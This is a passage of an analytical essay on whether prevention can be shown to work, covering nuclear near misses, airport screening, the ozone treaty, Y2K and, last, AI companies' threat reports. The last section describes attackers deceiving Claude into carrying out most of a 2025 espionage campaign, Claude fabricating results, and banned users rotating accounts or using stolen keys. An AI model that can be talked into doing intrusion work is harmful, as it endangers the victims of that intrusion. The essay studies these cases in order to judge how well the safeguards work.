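| Submarine B-59 | Contact with Moscow, and the American attempt to signal without seeming to attack | The captain's self-control and his talk with two officers | Partly: he was supposed to have Moscow's permission, but no lock enforced this |
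| Soviet false alarm | The satellites and the computers that checked their data | Petrov's judgement, with radar and senior commanders behind him | Mostly: checking warnings was his job, but he had to guess |

### Control, chance and disobedience

In *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, Weiner (2023) writes that this history can be read to mean either that the system "fails safe" or that coincidence and luck prevented the accidents.

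Near misses can be read as evidence that safeguards worked. Engineers add several layers of protection because they expect some to fail, so if three fail and the fourth holds, the design has worked. Human judgement can be one of those layers. An army puts an officer in front of a warning screen so that someone can ask whether the warning makes sense. Calling Petrov's decision lucky therefore seems to deny the system credit for employing him.

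Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made the case for luck in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He compared two theories of dangerous technology. According to the first, organisations can run it safely with enough training, backup systems and learning from mistakes. According to the second, serious accidents will eventually happen when a system is complex and its parts affect one another quickly. Sagan studied close calls in the American nuclear forces and concluded that the second theory explained them better. He attributed the narrow escapes to individuals' common sense, cautious behaviour by people outside the organisation, such as Soviet pilots, and plain luck.

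He also found that backup systems can create new dangers. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. It had been watching an American radar station so that commanders could tell whether a loss of contact with the station meant an attack or just a broken line. If one of its bombs had exploded, the station and the aircraft could have gone silent together, as they would have in a Soviet attack.

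Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote *Too Close for Comfort*, defines luck more strictly than most people do. He counts an escape as lucky if it did not depend on the controls, or if it depended on the controls failing, as when someone disobeys an order that would have led to disaster. The second Goldsboro bomb fits well, because a parachute failure helped to keep it from exploding. Petrov's case fits less well because, although his superiors could have seen him as breaking with procedure, assessing the warning was part of his duties.

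Sagan and Pelopidas are most persuasive about what organisations do after a near miss. In the mid-1970s, a review at Sandia found that nobody could calculate how likely some weapons were to detonate in an accident. Senior officials decided that because no weapon had detonated by accident, they could "do more studies" and improve the stockpile gradually. Some Sandia experts found this disturbing and identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but according to the National Security Archive, the same four types remained a concern. The officials had treated the lack of an explosion as evidence of safety, even though their own engineers had just said they could not show how safe the weapons were.

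After Goldsboro, Sandia's analysts urged the Air Force to speed up work already under way to remove the cords that had pulled out the safety pins. But bombers kept flying around the clock with nuclear weapons for another seven years, until after a crash in Spain and a later one at Thule (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

### Telling luck from control

In U.S. Bureau of Transportation Statistics figures, a near mid-air collision is classed as "critical" if chance, rather than a pilot's action, prevented it, and as "potential" if a pilot's action probably prevented it. As a rough guide, a distance of less than 100 feet between the aircraft counts as critical.

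When a person was the last barrier, the equivalent question is whether someone else in the same post would have done the same. Petrov suspected not, saying that his colleagues were career soldiers trained to obey orders, while he had a civilian education. But American crews also recognised two warnings of a Soviet attack as false, one in November 1979 caused by a training scenario and one in June 1980 caused by a faulty computer chip. This supports the view that checking by human operators is a real safeguard, but only weakly, because even if each crew had a one-in-five chance of getting it wrong, all three would have got it right about half the time.

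Machines are easier to judge because engineers can test them, and one accident can reveal a lot about a safety estimate. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation a "negligible factor", partly because four separate mechanisms had to operate for one to occur. If each mechanism had a 1% chance of failing in a crash, independently of the others, all four would fail once in 100 million crashes, and exactly three would fail about once in 250,000.

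Yet by Jones's count, three of the four safety devices failed at Goldsboro. A much more likely explanation is that the devices were not independent and that a bomber breaking up could disable several at once. If that happened in one crash in ten, and the last switch still had a 1% chance of failing, a bomb would detonate in one crash in 1,000. These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds for a wide range of them. The near miss can raise the estimated danger 100,000-fold, even though the last switch worked.

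After the accidents of the 1960s, officials set a new standard that the risk of an accidental detonation anywhere in the arsenal be no more than one in a million per year. Only this kind of engineering evidence could show whether the weapons met it, because by the rule of three, it would take three million years without an accidental detonation to show this from the record alone.

### Why counting near misses is not enough

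Near misses would give an estimate of the risk of nuclear war if researchers knew how often they led to one:

yearly rate of disaster = near misses per year × chance that a near miss escalates

The 13 cases that Lewis and colleagues list work out at 0.16 a year over the 81 years since 1945. Here is the result for two escalation chances, both of which a reasonable person might believe:

| Chance that a near miss escalates | Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of war in 100 years | Chance that all 13 would end harmlessly |
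|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16% | 15% | 88% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 80% | 25% |

The count of 13 is uncertain too. A sceptical historian might reject half the cases, and secret archives might contain as many again. That would halve or double the count, but the two escalation chances differ by a factor of ten, and someone could easily defend a figure below 1%. The 13 harmless endings do little to narrow this range, since they favour the lower chance over the higher by only about 3.5 to 1.

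Discovering more near misses would not necessarily mean the world was in more danger than we knew. Suppose historians found another 13 in addition to the 13 already known. The rate of near misses would double, but all 26 would have ended without a nuclear war, which is evidence that each one was less likely to escalate. Someone who began by thinking every escalation chance from 0 to 100% equally likely would estimate the chance at 1 in 15 after 13 harmless cases and 1 in 28 after 26. Multiplying that chance by the yearly rate of near misses gives a yearly risk of about 1.1% in both cases. Ignoring near misses and applying the same assumption to the 81 years without a nuclear war gives a similar figure, 1.2%.

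Counting near misses therefore adds almost nothing to counting years. To improve the estimate, researchers need evidence of how each near miss might have continued, such as switch tests, standing orders and witnesses' memories. An average can also mislead. If 12 of the 13 cases had a 0.1% chance of escalating and one had a 30% chance, almost all the danger came from that one, and settling what happened on B-59 might improve the estimate more than finding ten new incidents.

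In industries with many near misses, the count also depends on what people report. Tamuz warns that pilots file more or fewer voluntary reports as their incentives change, and those incentives include limited immunity from punishment. Controllers did not report one near miss over New York's La Guardia Airport because it did not meet the technical definition of an error. A falling count may mean that flying has become safer or that people have stopped reporting.

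### How people judge a narrow escape

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people recognise when a good outcome was due to luck. In one experiment, participants read about the manager of an unmanned space mission who had failed to look into a possible design problem. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or ran into the problem and survived only by luck. Participants judged the lucky manager much like the successful one, and better than the one whose mission failed.

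In a second experiment, participants decided whether to risk driving a Mars rover through bad weather. Everyone saw the same data on how often the rover failed, but one group also read a final paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk. Because the groups differed only in whether they read the paragraph, it is fair to conclude that it caused the difference in willingness. Dillon and Tinsley argue that people count near misses as successes and so feel safer.

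Some reassurance can be reasonable. Suppose engineers think a storm is equally likely to have a 10% or a 40% chance of disabling a rover, for an average risk of 25%. If rovers then get through three storms, the estimated risk for the next falls to about 17%. Relaxing is a mistake when the failure rate is already well established, or when the rover survived for a reason that will not recur. The experiment is also better evidence that the bias exists than of how strongly it affects someone in charge of real weapons, because a decision about an imaginary rover has no real consequences for the participant.

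Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that whether people learn from a near miss depends on how dangerous it looked. Safety data from 64 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 show that the airlines improved after their own and others' accidents, but learned from near misses only when the signs of danger were obvious. Dillon makes a similar point about natural disasters in *Close encounters*. People who remember a storm as a disaster that almost happened tend to prepare for the next one, while those who remember it as a disaster that did not happen may relax. But near misses do not always make people complacent. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha threatened South Carolina but struck North Carolina instead, and researchers found no sign that this false alarm made people less willing to evacuate when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

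### Learning from almost nothing

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how an organisation can learn from hardly any past cases. It explains why near misses are so easy to interpret in two ways. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them.

One strategy they describe is to collect more detail about a rare event and more people's interpretations of it. The Sandia engineers did this when they worked out what had happened to each bomb. If they had recorded only that neither exploded, they would have missed that the crash had turned the second bomb's switch to "armed".

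The other strategy is to simulate experience by working out what would have happened if some detail had been different. March and colleagues discuss the reliability of both methods, which here means roughly whether people agree on the lesson, and their validity, or whether the lesson is true. Everyone in an organisation may wrongly agree that its safeguards worked, so a lesson can be reliable without being valid.

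Simulation is the most direct way to estimate the missing chance of escalation, at least for false alarms. A military could send realistic false warnings to duty officers during unannounced drills, with the link to real weapons cut, and count how many pass them on as genuine. If 50 officers took part and none did, the upper limit on the chance of a mistake would be about 6% by the rule of three. That is more than anyone can learn from Petrov's one decision, although officers who suspect a drill may be calmer than he was.

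## What evidence can show that prevention worked?

A military could use false-alarm drills to test its officers without waiting for a crisis. Many other preventive measures are easier to check than nuclear deterrence because the harm used to be common, someone can safely imitate the attack, or some places went without the protection.

### Metal detectors and hijackings

Around 1970, hijackings were frequent enough to count. American aircraft were hijacked more than 27 times a year on average from 1968 to 1972. In January 1973 the US government made airports screen all passengers, and there were only 11 hijackings in total over the next four years.

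In 1978, the economist William Landes estimated how many more hijackings there would have been without screening. Using data up to 1972, he calculated how hijackings had varied with the chance of capture, the length of sentences, the number of flights and other factors. He then forecast that without screening, and with the chance of capture unchanged since 1972, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings by the end of 1976. Extending the old average would have given about 97 more, so a crude before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect of screening.

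Landes may still have given them too much credit, because in February 1973 the United States and Cuba, a favourite destination for hijackers, agreed to prosecute hijackers or return them. Many American hijackers of the time wanted a ransom or a free flight to Havana, and such people are probably easier to deter than committed terrorists.

A terrorist who can't get a gun onto an aircraft may attack something else. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) looked for this displacement in international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Its statistical model described how the number of each kind of attack changed from quarter to quarter and how the different kinds moved together, then estimated how far each number shifted when governments adopted any of six policies. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell, but kidnappings,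 other hostage-taking and assassinations rose. *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) had also found fewer hijackings and more hostage-taking of other kinds.

Displacement reduces the benefit but does not necessarily cancel it. In a hypothetical case where detectors prevent ten hijackings but cause six kidnappings, the number of attacks falls by only four. But if each hijacking endangers 100 passengers and each kidnapping endangers one person, the number of people endangered falls from 1,000 to six.

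The fall in hijackings and rise in kidnappings also suggests that people still wanted to take hostages but found aircraft too difficult. If terrorists had lost interest in violence, we would expect all kinds of attack to become rarer. A low threat, which is hard to rule out after a quiet decade, is therefore a much less plausible explanation here, although kidnappings might have increased in the 1970s for unrelated reasons.

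### Seven studies out of 20,000

Few counterterrorism measures have been evaluated even this well. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, reviewed the research for the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that assesses evidence on social policy. They found more than 20,000 publications on terrorism, but only 354 seemed at first to evaluate a measure. On closer reading, 21 of those made at least a minimal scientific attempt to link a measure to a result.

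Ten of these had a moderately rigorous design, such as a comparison with people or places without the measure, or an analysis of trends before and after it. Three of the ten were medical studies, on smallpox vaccination, nerve-agent treatment and anthrax testing, and the reviewers set them aside. The other seven included Landes's study and the two on displacement.

The seven studies contained 86 findings. Metal detectors reduced hijackings. Fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats did not appear to reduce attacks on either. Harsher punishment for hijackers and United Nations resolutions had no detectable effect. Military retaliation, such as the American raid on Libya in 1986, led to more attacks in the short run.

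The findings that reported a margin of error averaged 0.3 more attacks per period, with a 95% confidence interval from about one fewer to 1.6 more. The reviewers offered this average only as an illustration, because it mixes different kinds of attack and periods of different lengths.

Lum and colleagues concluded that they didn't know whether the programmes work, so their review isn't evidence from 20,000 studies that counterterrorism fails. They had no access to secret evaluations, and most measures had no public ones. The seven studies were also not independent of one another. Four had Enders, Sandler or Cauley as an author, and five relied on versions of the same chronology of attacks.

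Later Campbell reviews of related subjects found similar gaps. *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism* (Sydes, Hine and colleagues, 2023) found very little research on whether policing, courts and prisons reduce extremism. *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions* (Lewis and Marsden, 2025) examined programmes that assess individuals and plan support to keep them from violence, and concluded that their effectiveness "remains poorly understood". The gaps are partly due to the rarity of terrorism and partly to secrecy, some of which Lum and colleagues thought unwarranted.

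### Attacking a checkpoint on purpose

When real attacks are too rare to show whether security works, testers can stage harmless ones. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security had carried fake bombs and weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

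Screeners therefore caught about 4% of the testers. With only 70 attempts, the true rate for tests like these could have been anywhere from 1% to 12%. That is still far more precise than anything researchers could learn from years without an attack, because the testers knew exactly how many weapons had gone through. For the same reason, AI companies pay people to attack their safeguards.

Given this result, the lack of attacks almost certainly wasn't due to screeners quietly catching a stream of skilled bombers. If real bombers had been as hard to detect as the testers, screeners would have had about a one in 500 chance of stopping even two out of two. Either hardly anyone was attempting an attack, or something else was stopping attackers before they reached the airport.

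These test results don't show that airports could remove the checkpoints. The testers knew the procedures and could practise, while a terrorist gets one attempt and risks prison. Screening also forces a bomber to use a device small enough to hide, which may be less reliable. The man who tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 got his bomb past security in his underwear, but it failed to explode properly. Deterrence also depends on how well attackers believe the screening works, which may differ from how well it actually works.

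The publicity was also a rough test of deterrence. After June 2015 anyone could read that screeners had missed almost everything, yet no bombing of an American airliner followed. This suggests that few capable bombers had been deterred only by the screeners. The evidence is weak because the authorities also ordered changes at the checkpoints.

### The ozone layer without a treaty

Scientists can sometimes calculate what a planetary disaster would have been like, even though they can't stage a small, harmless version of one. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later agreements largely ended their production.

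Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world that never regulated ozone-destroying chemicals. In their model, sunlight, chemical reactions and the movement of air all affected one another. They assumed that production of the chemicals would grow by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer in the northern mid-latitudes, which include most of Europe and the United States.

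In the model, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics hardly changes until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years. Someone who judged the danger from measurements there would have had about seventy years of reassuring data. The model predicts the collapse because it includes the slow changes in air circulation that cause it, by cooling the region until it is cold enough for the reactions that produce the Antarctic ozone hole.

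The main reason to believe the simulation is that scientists have measured those reactions in laboratories and observed them in the atmosphere. The evidence for the danger therefore does not depend on the fact that the disaster never happened. But earlier models had left out the reactions that caused the Antarctic ozone hole, so it came as a surprise when British scientists reported it in 1985.

The model also has gaps. All-geo's *It's official*, an article on a geology blog, points out that the model leaves out how the extra CFCs, which are strong greenhouse gases, would affect sea surface temperature. The model also does not fully capture how more ultraviolet light would change the chemistry of the lower atmosphere. Neither gap seems likely to overturn the model's result that two thirds of the world's ozone would be lost.

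The assumption about human behaviour is more doubtful. Growth of 3% a year would have multiplied production about tenfold between 1987 and 2065. Governments would probably have acted as the damage became obvious, and the United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. The simulation therefore shows what regulation of any kind prevented. The treaty itself prevented only the additional damage that later or weaker regulation would have allowed, which is smaller, though perhaps still enormous.

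This method works less well when the threat comes from people. Chlorine reacts with ozone in the same way whatever governments do, whereas terrorists change their plans when airports install metal detectors.

### The computers that did not fail

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, came close to being a worldwide experiment, because every country faced the same deadline and some prepared much more than others. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they might read "00" as 1900. According to Slate's *Was Y2K a waste*, estimates of worldwide spending on preparations range from about $300 billion to $500 billion. The United States spent around $100 billion. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems.

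Both sides of the Y2K debate made predictions beforehand. In September 1999 a US Senate committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. The sceptics expected almost nothing to happen, even in countries that had done little to prepare. One sceptic, the Australian economist John Quiggin, relied partly on a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 35% of failures would come during 1999. No critical system was reported to have failed that year, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero. That was a little too confident, because even if seven critical systems were going to fail, each with a 35% chance of failing in 1999, there was a 5% chance that none would fail that year.

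The sceptics' prediction was much closer to what happened. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem listed hundreds of faults around the world but no serious disruption, and called the low level of trouble abroad "somewhat surprising". *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) concluded that most of the money had been wasted. Quiggin argued that, except with a few critical systems, organisations could have waited to see what broke and then repaired it.

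Defenders of the spending had two main replies. Robin Guenier, who ran the British campaign group Taskforce 2000, wrote that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong (Guenier 2000, *Y2K aftermath*). This is convincing for very poor countries but not for Italy, where computers were widely used. Quiggin adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble, because they were the most likely to store years as two digits.

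The other reply is that the latecomers used repairs made elsewhere. The Senate committee reported that the latecomers benefited from American diagnostic software and experience, and that multinational companies had fixed their own foreign sites. Many organisations set their clocks back, which postponed the problem. Quiggin objects that borrowed knowledge could not have helped much if engineers had to check vast numbers of devices one by one, and he asks why Australia did not copy Italy.

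The second reply is better than Quiggin allows, because once somebody has written a software repair, others can copy it, and some countries had to go first. Italy was therefore not truly unprotected. But if latecomers got similar protection for much less money, it is hard to believe that all the early spending was necessary.

Foreign problems may also have gone unreported. The committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the international co-ordinating centre, although reliable news services had reported many there. Its chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, said that some people abroad were "simply embarrassed", according to the Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. People could have kept quiet about faulty invoices, but they could hardly have hidden a national power cut.

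Small businesses allow a comparison within one country. Many American ones had not prepared for Y2K, and few reported serious trouble. The president's Y2K council thought that firms had fixed many faults quickly without telling anyone, and Quiggin takes this as proof that repairing systems after they failed was enough. It probably was for small firms, but it would have been riskier for a bank, which can't work out millions of accounts by hand for a week.

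Some of the best evidence came from testing, which discredited the most frightening part of the forecast before 1 January 2000. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of the chips embedded in lifts, power stations and other equipment to fail. By the last months of 1999, tests had lowered the estimate to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times less.

Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on Y2K, argued that private companies' spending proved the danger was real, because their boards would not have let them squander hundreds of millions of dollars (Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000)). Quiggin answers this well by pointing out that managers who skipped the repairs could expect blame and a lawsuit if systems failed, while those who overspent risked almost nothing. The spending is therefore evidence of what managers feared, including blame.

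The Y2K bug was real. Even after the repairs, some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice and an American spy satellite worked poorly for a time. Repairs to large, critical systems probably prevented much worse failures, while checking every device and small office probably prevented little. Nobody can say how much money went to each, because governments never seriously evaluated the work. Australia's effort, for example, cost an estimated A$12 billion, but the official account of it was only 17 pages long.

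### The preparedness paradox

Y2K also illustrates the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes the danger look imaginary. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* asked whether the world had fallen for "the biggest global con of all time". According to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, many people came to believe the problem had been exaggerated, perhaps to enrich programmers.

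An invented example shows when this conclusion is a mistake. Suppose the danger, if real, had an 80% chance of causing major disruption in a country that did nothing and a 5% chance in one that made thorough repairs. If the danger was imaginary, there would have been no disruption anywhere.

| Country | Chance of a quiet New Year if the danger was real | If it was imaginary | Likelihood ratio in favour of "imaginary" |
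|---|---|---|---|
| Made thorough repairs | 95% | 100% | 1.05 to 1 |
| Borrowed repairs that halved the risk | 60% | 100% | 1.7 to 1 |
| Did nothing | 20% | 100% | 5 to 1 |

New York's quiet New Year was almost worthless as evidence that Y2K was a hoax, because the city had prepared well. Italy had prepared much less, so its quiet New Year was better evidence, though how much better depends on how far fixes made elsewhere had protected it. Defenders of a measure can cite the paradox to dismiss the quiet in well-prepared places, but not in places that never adopted the measure.

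Guenier compared the Y2K repairs to fire insurance, which nobody regrets buying just because the house did not burn down. The comparison is a fair defence of the decision to make repairs under uncertainty, but it does not show that $100 billion was a reasonable price. Insurers can price fire cover sensibly because they know how often houses burn. Nobody had such a figure for Y2K, and Guenier himself notes that insurers would cover it only on near-impossible conditions.

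### Why voters reward the rescue

Politicians have little reason to find out which precautions work if voters don't reward them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with the presidential vote in nearly all 3,141 American counties in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. It tracked changes within each county and accounted for national swings in the vote, so lasting differences between places such as Florida and Vermont could not explain a link between spending and votes.

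Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. If a county's relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

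Yet the preparedness spending seems to have worked. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage over the next four years and about $15 in the long run. Natural disasters are common enough to make this calculation possible, since 95% of the counties had at least one damaging event in the three years before a given election. The four-year saving could plausibly range from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar, but even the lowest figure covers the cost. The estimate is also an average for past projects, and further spending would probably prevent less damage per dollar if governments had done the most useful work first.

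Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons for the voters' behaviour, including that nobody can see the damage a flood would have done without a levee, and that journalists prefer dramatic relief efforts to routine precautions. But they had no data on news coverage, and their results better fit a simpler explanation, that receiving money may have mattered more to voters than seeing a dramatic rescue on television. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, and gave no detectable credit for collective relief such as clearing debris.

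Other research, summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, found more public interest in preparedness than legislators usually assume. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports that people oppose spending on preparedness mainly because they lack information about its advantages, rather than because they lack personal experience of disasters. These findings can fit with Healy and Malhotra's, because people may favour preparedness without knowing whether their government has paid for any.

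Even when people notice, their interest may fade. In late 2006, about a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and other flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The questions differed, which exaggerates the fall, but the real fall was probably still large.

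Officials who want credit for prevention therefore have a reason to present it as a rescue. Voters can see a plot with a named suspect, a famous target and a last-minute arrest, but not a slightly lower risk of attack. This may help explain why the NSA's supporters preferred "54 attacks thwarted" to a careful account of what each programme had contributed. Healy and Malhotra mention airport security as a rare form of prevention that voters can see, and suspect it gets too much attention for that reason.

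### What the strong cases share

Researchers could judge metal detectors because they knew the base rate, which was dozens of hijackings a year before screening began. Scientists could observe the mechanism of ozone loss in the laboratory and over Antarctica, although there was no base rate for losing an ozone layer. For Y2K, researchers could compare countries and businesses that had done little to prepare with those that had done more. They could also check predictions published before anyone knew the result, but they had no base rate or agreed mechanism for catastrophe.

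One of these can give a rough answer, but a combination is much more convincing. The Y2K comparison would have been weaker if the sceptics had spoken up only in January 2000, when anyone could have explained the lack of major failures to suit their own view. The hijacking figures are more convincing because kidnappings rose, which suggested that the threat had not gone away.

Governments can't create a base rate for a disaster that has never happened, but they can often plan ahead to collect the other kinds of evidence. They could introduce a new screening machine at randomly chosen airports first, and send covert testers to airports with and without it. Recording predictions is even easier. For example, before the court's approval for Section 702 surveillance expires in March 2027, the intelligence agencies could record which kinds of leads they expect to lose, and how many. Reviewers with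 security clearance could check those predictions a year later.

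## Have AI companies' safeguards stopped serious misuse?

Covert testers can probe an AI company's safeguards as they do an airport's, but real criminals, spies and propagandists also test them when they try to misuse models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The companies train these models to refuse harmful requests, use automated filters called classifiers to scan conversations for signs of misuse, and ban accounts. They also publish threat reports on some of the users they catch, and these reports are the closest thing in AI to a list of foiled plots.

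### What the threat reports count

Most threat reports describe operations, which are groups of accounts that seem to serve the same people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas ranging from hacking and fraud to biology. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators find such cases through detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources.

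Anthropic says that the published cases are not typical and that it chose the "most notable and novel" ones. That is a sensible way to warn people about new dangers, but it does not show how well the safeguards work on average. In June 2026 Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking over the year to March. This sample is much larger, but it is not random either, because the company included only accounts with enough detail to analyse.

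OpenAI's recent reports cover fewer cases. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one group, which promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

Google is better placed to see the damage because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on Mandiant's work. When it came out in May, Google made an unusually careful claim of prevention. It said it had discovered an attacker's plan for a large attack using a previously unknown software flaw, probably with AI's help, and that this discovery "may have prevented" the attack. If so, the people who found the plan deserve the credit, and the case is little evidence of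 whether AI models refuse such requests.

All three companies say they "disrupt" misuse. The word can mean blocking someone's first request or banning an account after a theft, and Anthropic's September cases include both:

| Operation | What had happened before Anthropic acted | What was left to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage, mostly against Ukraine and Europe | Theft of email from at least eight organisations | Further thefts |
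| A lone French-speaking political hacker | Break-ins at 14 or more of 42 targets | Break-ins at the others and further leaks |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising company | Publication of at least 8,913 articles, with few signs of real readers | A real audience, which the sites might never have found |
| A platform for virus researchers in countries where Anthropic offers no service | Requests for help with a grant application, all blocked by a classifier | Claude's help with the research |

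Anthropic says it disrupted the operation behind the fake news sites "early, before it could build an authentic audience". But it also observes that influence operations often fail to reach real people. The operation had already produced nearly 9,000 articles in about 20 languages, so its lack of readers may have had more to do with the articles than with the ban.

Outsiders can check some of this by looking up the fake sites and accounts, and in July 2026 Microsoft published its own report on one part of the Russian operation. Another case, a pro-Russian radio campaign in the Central African Republic, began with a tip from an outside research group. But only Anthropic can read the conversations, and even it cannot use its own systems to follow an influence operation once the content has left Claude. Outsiders also cannot tell how many similar operations Anthropic missed.

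### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, which had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. The company estimated that Claude carried out 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

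There is reasonable evidence that the threat was real, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. The House Committee on Homeland Security's letter asking the company to testify (2025) took its description of the campaign from Anthropic's own report. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, then repeated the account under oath (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). A company would take a large risk by inventing an attack and telling Congress about it. But Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders could not check its account with them.

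Graham blamed China because the attackers' network pointed to China, the targets matched known Chinese interests, and the operators worked Chinese business hours, stopping for lunch and taking national holidays off. The hours suggest the operators were in China, but a criminal gang there might keep the same hours. The network could be much better evidence, but Anthropic has not published enough about it for others to judge. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

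Several security researchers were unimpressed. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont, who complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that other organisations could have looked for in their own systems. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can". According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a US senator alarmed by the case that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun meant that Anthropic wanted rules that would favour it over competitors such as Meta.

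Beaumont's complaint was the strongest. Graham later told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic had taken steps to share indicators with partners, including other AI companies. That may have helped the partners, but everyone else still had no way to check Anthropic's account. Anthropic seems to have improved on this since, because its September 2026 report includes indicators for many of its cases.

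Some researchers said in 2025 that AI agents could not yet carry out tasks with many steps without human help, but by late 2026 agents were doing so routinely. That progress does not prove that Claude did 80–90% of the work in September 2025. But the percentage matters mainly for predicting future attacks, since a victim loses the same data whether a person or a program steals it.

Most of the attempted intrusions failed, but a handful had succeeded and the attackers had taken data by the time Anthropic noticed. Claude hindered the attackers by making up results, such as passwords that did not work, so they had to check everything it reported. This was a fault in the model and not an effect of the safeguards. Similarly, a broken parachute helped to keep the second Goldsboro bomb from exploding.

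Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them, so some accounts may have stayed active for more than three weeks. Some organisations had already lost data before the bans. Anthropic wrote in its report that it "disrupted" the campaign, but heise online wrote that the company had reported that "the attack was prevented". Descriptions of the NSA's 54 cases shifted to a stronger verb in the same way.

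Warning the victims may have done more good than the bans. Anthropic found signs that the attackers had handed their access to other teams, who could keep using it without Claude. Victims who knew about the intrusion could shut those teams out, but Anthropic has not said how many did.

The bans could only prevent further intrusions. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 26 of the 30 targets were still secure and that each had a 10% chance of being broken into over the next few months if the attackers kept using Claude. If the attackers had no alternative to Claude, the bans would have prevented 2.6 intrusions on average. If they could have carried out four fifths of those intrusions without it, the bans would have prevented only about 0.5.

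### Where banned users go

This group could have replaced Claude with people. Graham estimated that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team with one human manager. A state that wants to spy on governments can hire ten hackers, so losing Claude probably made the campaign slower and more expensive but not impossible. A ban does more to hinder someone working alone. But the French-speaking hacker in the table ran a month-long campaign using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so even one person may be hard to shut out.

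Banned users also come back. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virus researchers' platform in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days. One person in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier ban.

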